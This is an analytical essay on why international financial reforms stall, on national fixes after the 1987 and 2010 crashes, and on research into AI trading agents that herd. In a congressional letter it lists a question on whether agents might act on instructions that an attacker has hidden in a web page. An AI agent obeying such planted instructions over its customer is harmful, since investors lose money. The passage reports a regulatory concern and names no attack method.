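The derivatives reform was a considerable success. Before 2008, banks and insurers sold one another contracts such as insurance against a borrower's default, and regulators could not see who owed what to whom. The G20 leaders decided in Pittsburgh that firms should report these contracts to central databases and pass the standardised ones through clearing houses, which stand between buyer and seller and guarantee payment. Many countries needed new laws to do this. The countries that account for the vast majority of the trading passed them, but progress among the others has almost stopped. Over the five years before the review, the number of FSB members with comprehensive reporting rules did not rise. National laws also still prevent authorities from sharing much of the data across borders,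 which they would need to do in a crisis that spread between markets.

Crypto-asset regulation shows that countries can fall short of the international standards they say they intend to meet. In a January 2024 survey, 93 per cent of FSB members said they had or planned a new or revised framework for crypto-assets, and 62 per cent expected to match the FSB's recommendations by 2025. In 2025, the FSB found that full alignment was still limited, even among countries that had finished their rules, and described cross-border cooperation as fragmented and inconsistent.

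Some of the good marks also deserve caution, because for about a dozen lesser reforms the review relies largely on members' own reports, many from 2022, that they have finished. Comparing early and late reforms is also not quite fair, since countries have had sixteen years to apply a standard from 2009 and only two to apply one from 2023.

Time alone does not explain the pattern, because the last Basel III package was due in January 2023 and large countries missed the date. The FSB suggests that closeness to the crisis may have spurred the early work, and that COVID-19 later drew regulators' attention elsewhere. That fits the idea of a policy window, a limited period when reform is politically possible. The window can close even after an international agreement, because each country must still decide to adopt each standard at home, and by then the ministers who remember the panic may have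 left office.

Soft standards can also disappear without anyone breaking them. In 2013 the FSB published a list of insurers that it considered dangerous to the world economy, modelled on its list of banks. It suspended the list in 2020 and dropped it in 2022, after insurance supervisors developed a different method for assessing risky activities across the whole sector. The change may well have been an improvement, but the flexibility that lets regulators correct a mistake also lets them abandon a rule under pressure, and it can be hard for outsiders to tell which has happened.

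### The last part of Basel III

The 2017 package was a harder test than the 2010 minimums because it restricted how the largest banks calculate risk. These banks may use their own statistical models to work out their risk-weighted assets, and a model that rates loans as safer lets a bank hold less capital. The package set an "output floor", which means a bank's risk-weighted assets must count as at least 72.5 per cent of what the Basel Committee's standard formula would give, however low the bank's own figure.

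If a bank's own models produce $60 billion of risk-weighted assets and the standard formula gives $100 billion, the floor raises the bank's figure to $72.5 billion. Its minimum common equity, at 4.5 per cent of risk-weighted assets, rises from $2.7 billion to about $3.3 billion. A bank whose models already gave $80 billion would be unaffected. Costs therefore fall unevenly among banks and among countries, and Verdier expected cooperation to fail under those conditions.

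The United States proposed its version in July 2023, and its banking agencies estimated that it would raise the common equity requirements of large bank holding companies by about 16 per cent overall. Banks campaigned against it with television advertisements warning of more expensive mortgages. In September 2024 the Federal Reserve's head of supervision outlined a version with a much smaller increase, but the agencies did not issue it before the change of administration. According to the FSB, at the end of September 2025 the United States had no final rule and had announced no new timetable.

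The European Union went further and applied most of the package from January 2025, with long transitional periods for the output floor. It postponed its finished rules on market risk, which cover possible losses on the securities and derivatives that banks trade, first to 2026 and then to 2027. The European Commission said that its banks would otherwise be at a disadvantage against competitors in countries that had not moved, above all the United States. Britain postponed its whole package to January 2027, also citing uncertainty about American plans.

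Each of these governments was willing to apply the rule as long as its main competitors did. Once the largest market stopped, the others had a defensible reason to wait, and each delay strengthened the case for another. There are gaps outside the rich countries too. By September 2025, India had taken no steps on two parts of the package, and most of Türkiye's rules were still in draft.

In May 2025 the heads of the Basel Committee's member institutions unanimously reaffirmed that they expected to apply Basel III in full, consistently and as soon as possible. The statement created no duty, so a country could join it without giving anything up. The Financial Stability Board expects nearly twenty years to pass between the start of work on Basel III and its full application, and sees no reason to think that future banking reforms will go faster.

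The FSB has tried to respond. Its chair, Andrew Bailey, told the G20 in October 2025 that it would shift from writing policy to getting existing policy applied (*FSB Chair Calls for Full Implementation of Global Financial Reforms*). In March 2026, the FSB said the next phase of the Quarles review would look for the root causes of the slowdown. The second report, which followed in October 2026, examines whether the FSB designs its policies in a way that helps countries implement them (Basar, 2026, *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins*). Better design could help where a recommendation is vague or ignores local conditions. It would have done little about the American delay, because the agencies understood the standard and had written a rule to match it.

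### Whether a treaty would have held better

The EU offers a partial test of whether binding law keeps states to agreed financial standards, because its members have bound themselves. When a Basel standard becomes an EU regulation, it applies in every member state on the same day, and a government can't leave it out to spare its own banks. This is a stronger constraint than exists between the EU and the United States. But it only stopped members from departing from Basel individually, since the EU as a whole still kept its derivatives exemption and postponed the market-risk rules.

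In trade, a determined major power weakened hard law about as effectively as it delayed soft law in banking. The WTO's dispute system was once the standard example of enforceable international law. From 2017 the United States blocked the appointment of new judges to the system's appeal body, which by December 2019 had too few members to hear new cases. Members' obligations are still legally binding, but a government that loses a dispute can now appeal to a body that cannot sit, and the ruling against it has no effect in the meantime.

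Sceptics' best argument against treaties is probably that they add little when a major power already firmly supports or opposes a rule. The United States or China could write a rule on AI in finance into its own law if it wanted one, and could refuse to sign a treaty, or sign and then obstruct it, if it did not. On this reasoning, a binding treaty adds most when a government mildly favours a rule but is under pressure from its own companies. The American debate over the last Basel package may have been such a case. A treaty deadline would have given regulators an argument that the banks could not easily answer, although the Senate might never have approved the treaty.

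### When soft law holds and when it erodes

Soft law in finance has held best where national authorities turned it into domestic law soon after the crisis. The Basel Committee's 4.5 per cent capital minimum has outlasted several changes of government in the United States and Europe. It no longer depends on the Committee's authority, because lowering it would require a public rule-making or legislative process in which politicians would have to explain why banks should be less safe. The United States has not adopted the Committee's 2017 package, so opponents there only had to block a new rule, which is much easier than repealing an existing one.

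A standard also lasts longer when outsiders can check it. Anyone can read a bank's capital ratio, but the FSB's 2025 recommendations on borrowing by investment funds and other non-bank firms leave so much to national discretion that the FSB expects to have trouble monitoring them. A country can hardly fail to comply with a standard like that, so other countries and investors have little to object to.

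Coordination does not strictly require a recent crisis, but it is slower without one. Since 2020 the G20 has had a plan to make payments between countries cheaper and faster. Nobody opposes the goal, but no disaster has made it urgent. Bailey warned in 2025 that the 2027 targets were unlikely to be met worldwide, and in November 2026 the Financial Stability Board's *Further work by jurisdictional authorities and private sector necessary to enhance cross-border* (2026) placed the remaining burden on national authorities and private companies.

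After an AI-driven crash, regulators could probably agree within a year or two on measures that resemble the early reforms, such as requiring banks to hold more capital against loans to heavily indebted AI companies, or requiring firms to report serious AI failures within a fixed number of hours. Both measures give supervisors a number to check, and national agencies may already have the powers to impose them. A standard on how independently a trading agent may act would be much harder to maintain, because supervisors would have to judge systems that change every few months, and a country that interpreted the standard loosely could always claim that it had complied.

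This model's greatest weakness for AI is its slow timetable. Even the successful part of Basel III took more than four years from agreement to full legal force, which is a long time in AI, and banks in 2015 still did business in much the same way as in 2010. Regulators can move faster when they ask for less, as the FSB did with its sound practices on AI, which took about four months from draft to final text.

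## The case that each country would fix its own markets

A government can usually fix a fault in its own stock market without asking any other government. The United States did so after the crashes of 1987 and 2010, both of which were made worse by automatic selling. In 2010 the first new rule took effect within six weeks of the crash. People who expect only domestic fixes after an AI-driven crash think regulators would respond the same way again. If those fixes worked, governments would have little reason to negotiate international rules.

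### The crash of October 1987

The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell by 31 per cent in four trading days in October 1987. On 19 October alone it lost 22.6 per cent, compared with 12.8 per cent on the worst day of the 1929 crash. President Reagan gave a task force under Nicholas Brady, an investment banker, 60 days to find out why.

The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988) found that the October 1987 crash began with ordinary bad news, including an unexpectedly large trade deficit. Funds that used portfolio insurance then made it much worse. This strategy aimed to limit losses by selling stock index futures, contracts whose value follows the index, as the market fell. As prices dropped further, the funds had to sell more, whatever the price. Other investors saw these sales coming and tried to sell first. Only about 3 per cent of US shares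 changed hands during the decline, but the market lost $1 trillion in value.

Each fund had assumed it would find buyers, which was reasonable until they all sold at once. Brady's report called this an "illusion of liquidity", liquidity being the ease of trading without moving the price. AI models that react alike could create the same illusion.

The report's main finding was that shares, options and futures had become one market, although separate exchanges and agencies ran each part. It recommended circuit breakers that would stop all three together, a single agency to coordinate them, common systems for clearing trades and monitoring the markets, and consistent rules on margin, the deposit that a trader must put up. These were all changes for the United States to make, although share prices had fallen in every major market that month and Hong Kong had closed its exchange for the rest of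 the week. The crash did not lead governments to negotiate a treaty on stock markets.

US exchanges adopted the first circuit breakers in October 1988. A fall of 250 points in the Dow, then about 12 per cent, would stop trading for an hour, and a fall of 400 points would stop it for two. Trading had broken down piecemeal on 20 October 1987 as sellers overwhelmed the exchanges, and regulators thought a planned halt would do less damage than an improvised one. *10 Years After*, a paper by staff of the US securities regulator, lists other domestic reforms from the following decade, such as faster settlement of trades.

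### Half an hour on 6 May 2010

By 2010 computers placed most orders in US markets. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, investigated the flash crash in May of that year. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the agencies' joint staff report at length and adds evidence from the records of every futures account involved.

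At 2:32 p.m. in New York, with traders already nervous, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. The E-mini is a future on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. The company's program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price. If 100,000 contracts had changed hands in that minute, for example, it would try to sell 9,000 in the next. Much of the volume that afternoon came from fast traders passing the same contracts among themselves. Heavy volume usually means there are plenty of buyers, but here the program could sell faster even as real buyers became scarce.

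High-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade within fractions of a second and avoid holding much for long, bought some of the contracts at first, but together they never held more than about 4,000. Slower market makers, who also profit by trading with both buyers and sellers, never held more than 1,500. Meanwhile, investors with longer-term reasons to sell were offering about 30,000 more contracts than similar investors wanted to buy. Shortly before 2:45, the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 of their contracts, and the price fell further.

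By 2:45:28 buyers' waiting orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), which runs the E-mini market, has an automatic safeguard that pauses trading when the next trades would push the price too far. At that moment the safeguard stopped trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter and cancel orders but not complete a trade. The market reopened with an auction at 2:45:33, and the price steadied and then began to rise.

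Individual shares kept falling. Many firms had switched off their trading systems, and some sell orders met only "stub quotes", bids as low as a cent that market makers posted just to meet their duty to quote a price. Procter & Gamble fell by about 36 per cent. The SEC's chair reported that month that one share had opened above $40, traded at a penny and closed above $40 again. The Dow was down almost 1,000 points at its lowest but finished the day down 348, or 3.2 per cent.

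By 3:08 most prices had returned to normal. More than 20,000 trades had gone through at prices at least 60 per cent above or below those at 2:40, and after the close the exchanges agreed to cancel them. The SEC counted 286 securities with cancelled trades. Trades closer to the 2:40 price were not cancelled, so an investor whose shares had sold at half that price had to accept the loss.

### The dispute over the cause

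The staff report traced the crash to the mutual fund company's sale and other programs' response to it. CME Group, which owns the futures exchange, argued that its market had stayed orderly and that the real disorder was in shares. Around the worst moment, the E-mini's price range was only a fifth as wide as that of the main fund tracking the same index. CME had a commercial reason to make this argument, but the argument is consistent with the penny trades, which all happened in the stock market.

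Kirilenko and colleagues tested whether high-frequency traders behaved unusually on 6 May. They measured how traders' holdings changed from second to second as the price moved on three ordinary days, then checked whether that relationship changed while prices fell on 6 May. It changed for the slower market makers but not for the high-frequency traders. On the ordinary days, high-frequency traders accounted for about 34 per cent of aggressive buying, in which a buyer accepts a seller's price at once, but for almost 58 per cent just before the price rose. They were apparently taking offers that slower traders had not yet updated. If they traded on 6 May as they did every day, regulators could not have prevented the crash by finding and removing a faulty program.

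Five years later the US government accused Navinder Sarao, who traded from his home in west London. He had used a program for spoofing, which means misleading other traders about supply or demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. The CFTC's *Release Number 7486-16* says that he successfully manipulated the E-mini on at least 12 days, including 6 May. His false sell orders that afternoon were worth between $170 million and $200 million and made up 20 to 29 per cent of all sell orders waiting in the market, according to Hedgeweek.

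Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. He admitted to at least $12.8 million in illegal gains, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*. After he helped prosecutors identify other cheats, the judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

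His plea did not settle what had caused the crash. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, examined the trading in detail and agreed with the original staff report. They thought it "highly unlikely" that Sarao's orders could have caused the crash, in a passage quoted in FindKnowDo's *Academics Deconstruct the Flash Crash of 2010*. The timing supports their view, since Sarao's program cancelled its orders at 2:40, five minutes before the price reached its lowest point. He had also manipulated the market on at least 11 other days without a comparable crash. The CFTC claimed only that his orders contributed to the imbalance, which could be true even if the mutual fund's sale mattered far more.

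US regulators approved the first new trading halts in June 2010 without waiting to learn what had caused the crash, nearly four months before the staff report and five years before Sarao's arrest. A halt works the same way whether prices are falling because of a clumsy order, a fraud or an AI model's misreading. Domestic fixes therefore need much less agreement about blame than a treaty would, which matters even more if investigators cannot trace a crash to AI.

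Binding international law did play a small part. Britain sent Sarao to Chicago under its extradition treaty with the United States. That treaty covers serious crimes in general, so neither government needed a new one about markets.

### What regulators changed after 2010

| Measure | Adopted | What it does | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-stock pauses | June 2010 | Stop a share for five minutes after a 10 per cent move within five minutes | US exchanges |
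| Market access rule | November 2010 | Makes brokers check customers' orders against preset limits before the orders reach an exchange | US brokers |
| IOSCO recommendations on trading technology | October 2011 | Ask regulators to see that trading venues have controls such as halts | No one |
| Limit up-limit down | 2012, in use from April 2013 | Blocks trades outside a moving price band | US exchanges and brokers |
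| Consolidated audit trail | July 2012 | Collects orders and trades in US shares and options in one record | US exchanges and brokers |
| MiFID II | 2014, in use from January 2018 | Makes firms test and control their trading algorithms, and venues able to halt trading | EU member states and, through their laws, firms and venues |

The EU's MiFID II directive is the exception, since it bound member states to common rules. The EU could pass it because it already had a parliament, a court and a shared financial market. The only joint product of the EU, the United States and the rest of the world was a set of recommendations from IOSCO, which the G20's leaders had requested in November 2010. Countries remained free to choose their own safeguards, and they chose different ones. Many European exchanges respond to a sudden price move with a short auction, while Tokyo limits how many yen each share's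 price can move in a day.

The SEC had proposed the market access rule in January 2010, before the crash. The rule ended some brokers' practice of letting customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name without any checks. The crash hastened a rule that officials had already drafted, just as Chernobyl had hastened the nuclear accident conventions.

Domestic fixes can also stall. The main argument for a consolidated audit trail was that investigators had needed months to piece together half an hour of trading from scattered records. The SEC ordered one in 2012, but brokers did not start reporting to it until 2020, and its cost and collection of personal data remained contentious long afterwards. FindKnowDo's *House Republicans Press SEC to Delay CAT Funding* reports that three members of Congress asked the SEC to delay a new funding model until it had reviewed the whole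 system. In 2015, the CFTC proposed rules on automated trading that would have made some trading firms register. Firms objected, and in 2020 the CFTC replaced the proposal with general principles for exchanges.

### How a price band works

Limit up-limit down replaced the single-stock pauses, which took effect only after a share had traded at a bad price. The newer system blocks trades outside a price band, which for a large company's shares is normally 5 per cent either side of the average price over the previous five minutes.

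Suppose that average is $60. The share may then trade between $57 and $63. A program sends an order to sell 50,000 shares at any price, and buyers take 30,000 of them at prices down to $57. The other 20,000 stay on offer at $57. If they are still on offer after 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the share pauses trading in it on every US market for five minutes, then reopens it with an auction.

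The band moves with the average price. If trading continues and the average falls to $58.80, the new limits are $55.86 and $61.74. A share can still lose a third of its value in an afternoon if investors keep deciding it is worth less, but it can't drop from $40 to a penny in a few seconds.

A separate circuit breaker covers the whole market. It stops all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent below its previous close, and again if the fall reaches 13 per cent. A fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day.

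### The record of circuit breakers

The 1988 circuit breakers first stopped trading on 27 October 1997. Exchanges had raised the thresholds to 350 and 550 points, but share prices had risen much faster, so 350 points was only 4.5 per cent of the Dow. Trading halted at 2:36 p.m. and resumed at 3:06. By 3:30 the Dow had fallen 550 points, which closed the market for the day. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets (1998), a committee of US financial regulators, found that the markets had been coping well and had not needed to halt. It thought fear of the second halt may have sped up the selling. Six months after the fall, regulators approved new thresholds set as percentages.

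On 24 August 2015 the price bands themselves caused confusion. Investors worried about China's economy rushed to sell at the opening, and US exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. Exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares and themselves trade like shares, did worst. Dealers normally keep a fund's price in line with its basket by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other, but they could not do this properly while many of the shares were paused. Some funds briefly fell by more than a third, far more than the shares they held. The S&P 500 never fell by 7 per cent, so the market-wide breaker was not triggered. The exchanges later changed how paused securities reopen.

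China's experience was worse. On 4 January 2016 it introduced a circuit breaker that stopped trading for 15 minutes if an index of 300 large companies fell by 5 per cent, and for the rest of the day if it fell by 7 per cent. The index triggered both halts on the first day. On 7 January it fell by 5 per cent within about 15 minutes. When trading resumed, the loss reached 7 per cent in roughly two minutes. The regulator suspended the system that evening.

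As the coronavirus spread, the US market fell far enough to reach its 7 per cent threshold on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, and trading stopped for 15 minutes each time. The index did not reach the 13 per cent threshold on any of those days, though it closed 12 per cent down on the 16th.

In 1994 the economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam explained why a circuit breaker might cause the fall it is meant to interrupt. An investor who would otherwise wait until tomorrow to sell may sell today if the market might close first. This motive grows stronger as the price nears the limit, so the limit acts like a magnet. In a later model by Hui Chen and colleagues, investors who have borrowed to buy shares cut their holdings before a halt because they could not trade during it. Their selling lowers prices and makes a halt more likely.

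| Date | First halt | Next halt | Time from reopening to the next halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 October 1997, United States | 4.5% | 7.2%, closed for the day | 24 minutes |
| 7 January 2016, China | 5% | 7%, closed for the day | About 2 minutes |
| March 2020, United States | 7% | 13%, for 15 minutes | Not reached |

In the first two cases, the second limit was close and would shut the market for the day, so investors had good reason to sell quickly. In 2020 it was 6 percentage points away and would have paused trading for only 15 minutes. A working group of US exchanges and brokers reviewed the 2020 halts and found no significant sign that selling had sped up near the limit. Its members run the system, so its finding calls for some caution, and China's many small investors may behave differently from American funds. Still, the cases suggest that the spacing of the limits matters a good deal,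 and each country corrected its own mistake without asking other countries.

Trading halts give investors time, but they can't fix a bad investment. US shares lost about a third of their value in February and March 2020 despite the four halts, and began to recover only when the Federal Reserve promised huge support. If AI companies could not repay their debts, a halt would not change that.

### Why a fault at home creates little demand for a treaty

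Whoever runs an exchange can control all trading on it. A program in Singapore selling US shares on a US exchange must send its orders to the exchange's computers, which can reject or hold them. The US government can regulate these orders without Singapore's consent, and without even knowing what kind of program sent them. Brokers' checks provide a second point of control.

A treaty is worth negotiating only for the harm a country can't prevent alone. Suppose flash crashes would cost a country's investors $10 billion a year, and its own trading halts prevent $9 billion of that. A treaty could save at most the remaining $1 billion, and the government would probably decide that this didn't justify years of negotiation and less control over its own markets. But if halts prevented only $3 billion because the selling moved abroad, a treaty could save up to $7 billion a year.

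The flash crash of 2010 was largely a domestic problem. The large order, the falling share prices and most of the investors who lost money were in the United States, and so were the exchanges that could fix it. A successful national fix also removes pressure for international rules, because once trading halts exist and prices have recovered, a minister who proposes a treaty has to explain what it would add.

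The argument for domestic fixes is strongest for selling spirals on an exchange. It is weaker for some other AI-driven crashes. If a failure at one AI supplier stopped payments in thirty countries, for example, no exchange could repair it.

### Markets that cross borders and stay open

Even selling spirals do not always happen on one country's exchange during its working day. The E-mini already traded almost around the clock in 2010, and in 2024 the SEC approved a stock exchange, 24X, that planned to open for 23 hours on weekdays. The price bands on individual US shares apply only from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. In February 2024, the ride-hailing company Lyft published an earnings report after the close that mistakenly forecast ten times the intended improvement in one profit measure. *Selling Spirals* (Frazier, 2024) recounts that trading programs quickly bought the shares, which rose by about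 60 per cent before people noticed the error. The United States could close this gap alone by extending the bands into the night.

Currency markets are harder for one country to control because banks trade directly with one another all over the world, with no single exchange to halt. Just after midnight in London on 7 October 2016, the pound plunged against the dollar within minutes. Frazier puts the fall at 6 per cent, while central bankers who investigated for the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, put it at about 9 per cent. CME paused its futures on the pound, which was a sensible safeguard for its own market, but the investigators thought the pause may have deepened the fall elsewhere, since some dealers relied on the futures price and stopped quoting when it disappeared. No treaty followed. Central banks and dealers finished a global code of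 conduct for currency trading the next year, but it is voluntary and was already in preparation before the crash.

A mistake in one country can also hurt investors in another. On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but accidentally created an order to sell $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked part of it, but an algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe before the trader cancelled the rest. Prices in Stockholm and other Nordic markets dropped sharply for a few minutes. The Nordic governments could not regulate a trading desk in London, but British regulators fined Citigroup nearly £62 million two years later. The case mostly supports the view that home regulators suffice, though it depended on Britain's willingness to punish a failure that did most of its harm abroad.

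Crypto-assets are the hardest case for this argument. They trade every hour of the week on exchanges in many countries, with no common circuit breaker, so a halt on one exchange can send sellers to another. When prices collapsed in October 2025, exchanges forcibly closed about $19 billion of customers' leveraged positions within a day, but governments still did not start work on a treaty.

Brady's one-market argument could also be used against leaving regulation to each country. If the same AI models come to trade shares in New York, currencies in London and crypto-assets everywhere, those markets will also behave more like one, and the same logic would favour a single coordinating body. But the United States set up a working group of existing regulators instead of the single agency Brady proposed, even though Congress had authority over all of them. Separate countries would find such an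 agency far harder to create because they have no common legislature.

### AI agents that trade for retail investors

In 2026 US brokers began letting ordinary customers hand their trading to AI agents. Public started on 31 March and Robinhood on 27 May, according to Finder's *Is Agentic Trading Safe?*. A customer can connect an agent made by another company, give it a goal and leave it to place orders.

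On 23 June seven Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee, led by Bill Foster and Brad Sherman, wrote to the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, about AI trading agents. Foster and Sherman (2026) pointed out that brokers state in their disclaimers that they do not supervise or audit the agents, while the companies that build the agents have worked largely outside securities law, so it is unclear who is responsible for a bad trade. They also feared that agents trained on similar data would sell at the same time and deepen a market fall.

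Their thirteen questions covered, among other things:

- whether the SEC had required limits on the size of orders, or logs of what agents do
- whether a broker keeps its usual duties when the customer chooses the agent
- when an AI developer would have to register as a broker or investment adviser
- whether agents might act on rumours, invented facts or instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page
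- whether Congress needed to pass a new law

None of the letter's questions concerned foreign regulators or an international standard. A letter to a national agency will naturally focus on that agency's powers, so this is only mild evidence for the prediction that politicians look first to domestic law. The letter also urged the SEC to return to the issues in its 2023 proposal on brokers' use of predictive technology, which it had withdrawn in June 2025.

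Foster and Sherman asked for answers by 31 July. In mid-August the blog elmerdata.ai found no public reply, though it noted that the SEC had spoken about AI agents in finance on other occasions. The blog still found none at the start of September (elmerdata.ai, *AI Is Now a Financial Stability Problem*).

The existing rules would catch some failures. The market access rule covers an agent's orders as well as a person's, but brokers check each customer's orders separately. If 200,000 customers' agents read the same false report and each sells $5,000 of shares, every order is small enough to pass, even though together they total $1 billion. By comparison, the mutual fund company's program had sold about $1.9 billion of futures by the five-second pause in 2010. Price bands would limit the damage, but no existing rule would stop the selling from starting.

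Frazier describes several ways to act earlier, all of which a single country could adopt. Regulators could require firms to disclose which models they rely on. Andrew Lo of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has proposed that large institutions send their positions to regulators in encrypted form, so that officials could see a dangerous build-up without learning who holds what. Albert Kyle, who worked on the Brady report and is one of Kirilenko's co-authors, would have traders state how fast they want to buy or sell and spread each order continuously through the day. That would directly address the problem of 2010, when a program sold faster as buyers disappeared. The economist Tyler Cowen expects the danger to shrink without such rules, because more AI models should produce more varied strategies.

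None of these proposals had gained much momentum by the end of 2024. Competition may be one reason. Warner (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to the Treasury to ask for clearer rules on AI agents in finance, partly because he feared that uncertainty would put American companies at a disadvantage. A government with that worry may avoid strict limits even at home.

If it did impose them, trading could move abroad, and regulators would then have a reason to want common rules. Share trading is unlikely to move much, since most US investors trade US shares through US brokers. Crypto trading might, because a customer who dislikes one exchange's limits can often open an account at an exchange in another country within minutes. Robinhood said in July that its agents would trade crypto-assets next.

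## Whether a crash could be traced to AI

A trading halt works no matter what started the selling, but governments could hardly agree on rules for AI after a crash without knowing what AI had done. Investigators would have to show both that AI systems took part and that the crash would have been milder without them.

Automated failures are easiest to trace when they happen inside one firm. On 1 August 2012 the US broker Knight Capital had 212 orders from customers to carry out, and in three-quarters of an hour its system flooded the market with over 4 million orders of its own. The mistake cost the firm over $460 million. The failure began when old code became active again on one of its servers, as Wang and Saxena (2026) recount in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*. The cause of the 2010 flash crash is still disputed, even though investigators had the records of every futures account involved.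 An AI-driven crash could resemble either case, depending on how AI caused it.

### Many models, one trade

In 2023 Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, predicted that AI would cause a financial crisis, perhaps as early as the late 2020s, if regulators did not act soon. Frazier quotes him guessing that people would say afterwards, "Aha! There was either one data aggregator or one model" that everyone had relied on.

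Tyler Cowen is more hopeful. He expects more models to bring more varied strategies, partly because firms with unusual models should earn more for their clients. He also assumes that different models trade differently, and researchers have begun to measure whether they do.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven language models 64 market situations. They removed the part of each model's trades that responded to a gap between the price and the asset's true value, then compared the rest across all 21 pairs of models. Pairs of more capable models behaved more alike. Having the same developer had no significant effect.

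Similar behaviour matters because it puts a limit on what variety can achieve. If each of N agents has leftover trades with variance σ², and the average correlation between agents is ρ, the variance of their average trade is:

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Adding agents shrinks the term divided by N but leaves ρσ² unchanged. In the experiment, σ² was 0.021 and ρσ² was 0.010, so ten such models would have a combined variance of about 0.011, and a thousand would still have 0.010. Ten independent models would have 0.002.

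The sample is only seven models, but the result counts against Cowen. It would also make a crash harder to investigate, because sellers who used five different companies' models might still have acted alike. Copies of one model are probably even more alike. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, a 2026 paper, found that ten copies of the same model had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters.

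### Experiments with AI traders

Agreement among AI traders can also steady a market. Ross and colleagues simulated a market where an asset's true value rose from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. As language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random, the price followed the true value more closely. The researchers then showed every AI trader the same commentary in each round, which claimed that the stated value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. When all the traders were AI, pricing errors reached five to seven times the baseline, and the market was less stable than one with only random traders.

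Wang and Saxena measured how three language models traded a single shareholding, then built a simulated market in which hundreds of agents made the same choices. A large sale by an outside investor, similar to the one in 2010, lowered the price by 9.2 per cent. With 400 agents whose model tended to sell when prices fell, the same sale lowered it by 17.3 per cent. Another model did not trade on price changes alone, so its copies would not have deepened the fall. The simulated share was thinly traded, and 400 small investors' agents would affect a large company's share price much less.

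Wang and Saxena could measure the agents' effect exactly because they ran the same simulated hour with and without them. Nobody can do that with a real market, and even rerunning the AI systems could mislead. *Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models in a laboratory market where six agents forecast an asset's price over 50 periods. The price depended on their average forecast, and the asset's dividends implied a value of 60. Some models kept the price near 60, while others produced bubbles, which the researchers defined as a price above 300 for at least three periods in a row.

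When the researchers mixed the models, the same set-up sometimes produced a stable price and sometimes produced a series of bubbles, without an outside shock. Some advanced models that usually traded on the asset's value began to follow the trend when others did. Variety therefore did not bring the stability Cowen expects. If investigators reran a crash with the same agents and the market stayed calm, that would not prove the agents had been harmless.

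The best experimental evidence on the other side is in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI: Taming the Animal Spirits*, by Hansen and Lee (2025), two economists in the US Federal Reserve system. They asked whether AI agents herd, meaning that they ignore their own information and copy other traders. They gave four language models an experiment that other economists had run with 32 finance professionals in London.

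Each trader in the experiment receives a private signal about whether an asset is worth 0 or 100, and the signal is right 70 per cent of the time. The trader also sees the price and what earlier traders did. Hansen and Lee call a decision rational if the trader would buy on a signal of 100 and sell on a signal of 0.

| Version of the experiment | Rational decisions, professionals | Rational decisions, AI agents |
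|---|---|---|
| Copying others never pays | 46% | 61% |
| Copying others sometimes pays | 51% | 97% |

The AI agents did not herd in either version, partly because they gave too little weight to what other traders knew. In one round, the price had fallen to about 15.5 after four sales in a row. An agent chose to buy even on a bad signal, reasoning that a 30 per cent chance of 100 was worth 30. It ignored the four sales, which suggested that the asset was worthless.

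In the second version of the experiment, Hansen and Lee told the models when copying would be profitable. The agents then herded in 47 per cent of decisions, and their average earnings roughly quadrupled. A bank that tuned its agents for profit might therefore bring herding back. The choice of colours also affected the results. When red stood for good news and green for bad, the models traded against their signals in a quarter of decisions, mostly because one model got every decision wrong.

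These results are compatible with Gensler's warning. The experiment gave each agent its own signal, so an agent that ignored the crowd added some independent judgment to the market. If thousands of agents read the same news feed, they could all sell at the same moment even if each ignored the others. Hansen and Lee left shared models out of their study, and the models they tested date from 2024 and early 2025.

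### Proving that shared models were to blame

To blame shared models for a real crash, investigators would need to know which model and version led to each order, what information it had received and when it had acted. They could then look for a comparison group, such as accounts run by people who held similar shares and saw the same news. If those people sold much less, AI probably made the fall worse.

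The main rival explanation is that everyone had good reason to sell. Economists use the term "spurious herding" for traders who act alike because they have similar information. Shared data could also lead traders to sell together without shared models. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) point out in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* that major vendors such as Bloomberg supply the same standardised data to many institutions, and that regulation also creates common data requirements.

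If false news set off the selling, whoever wrote it would share the blame. Older technology can also react just as badly to false news. In April 2013, attackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. US shares lost about $136 billion in value within minutes, years before anyone traded with language models.

### A run that starts sooner

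AI could also turn a manageable shock into a run, in which investors pull out their money because they expect others to do so. Danielsson, of the London School of Economics, and Uthemann, of the Bank of Canada, model this as a choice between running and staying.

An investor who stays pays c, such as the cost of financing a position, and receives b if no crisis follows. An investor who runs neither gains nor loses money. The system's strength, θ, is the share of investors who would have to get out to cause a crisis. AI investors make up a share μ of all investors and always get out in time. Human investors are slower and succeed only with probability p.

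If everyone tried to run, the share who got out would be (1 − μ)p + μ. An investor who is undecided does not know how many others will run and, in effect, treats every outcome between nobody and that maximum as equally likely. The chance of avoiding a crisis is then θ divided by the maximum. Staying breaks even when that chance, multiplied by b, equals c. This gives the threshold below which investors run:

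θ* = (c/b)[(1 − μ)p + μ]

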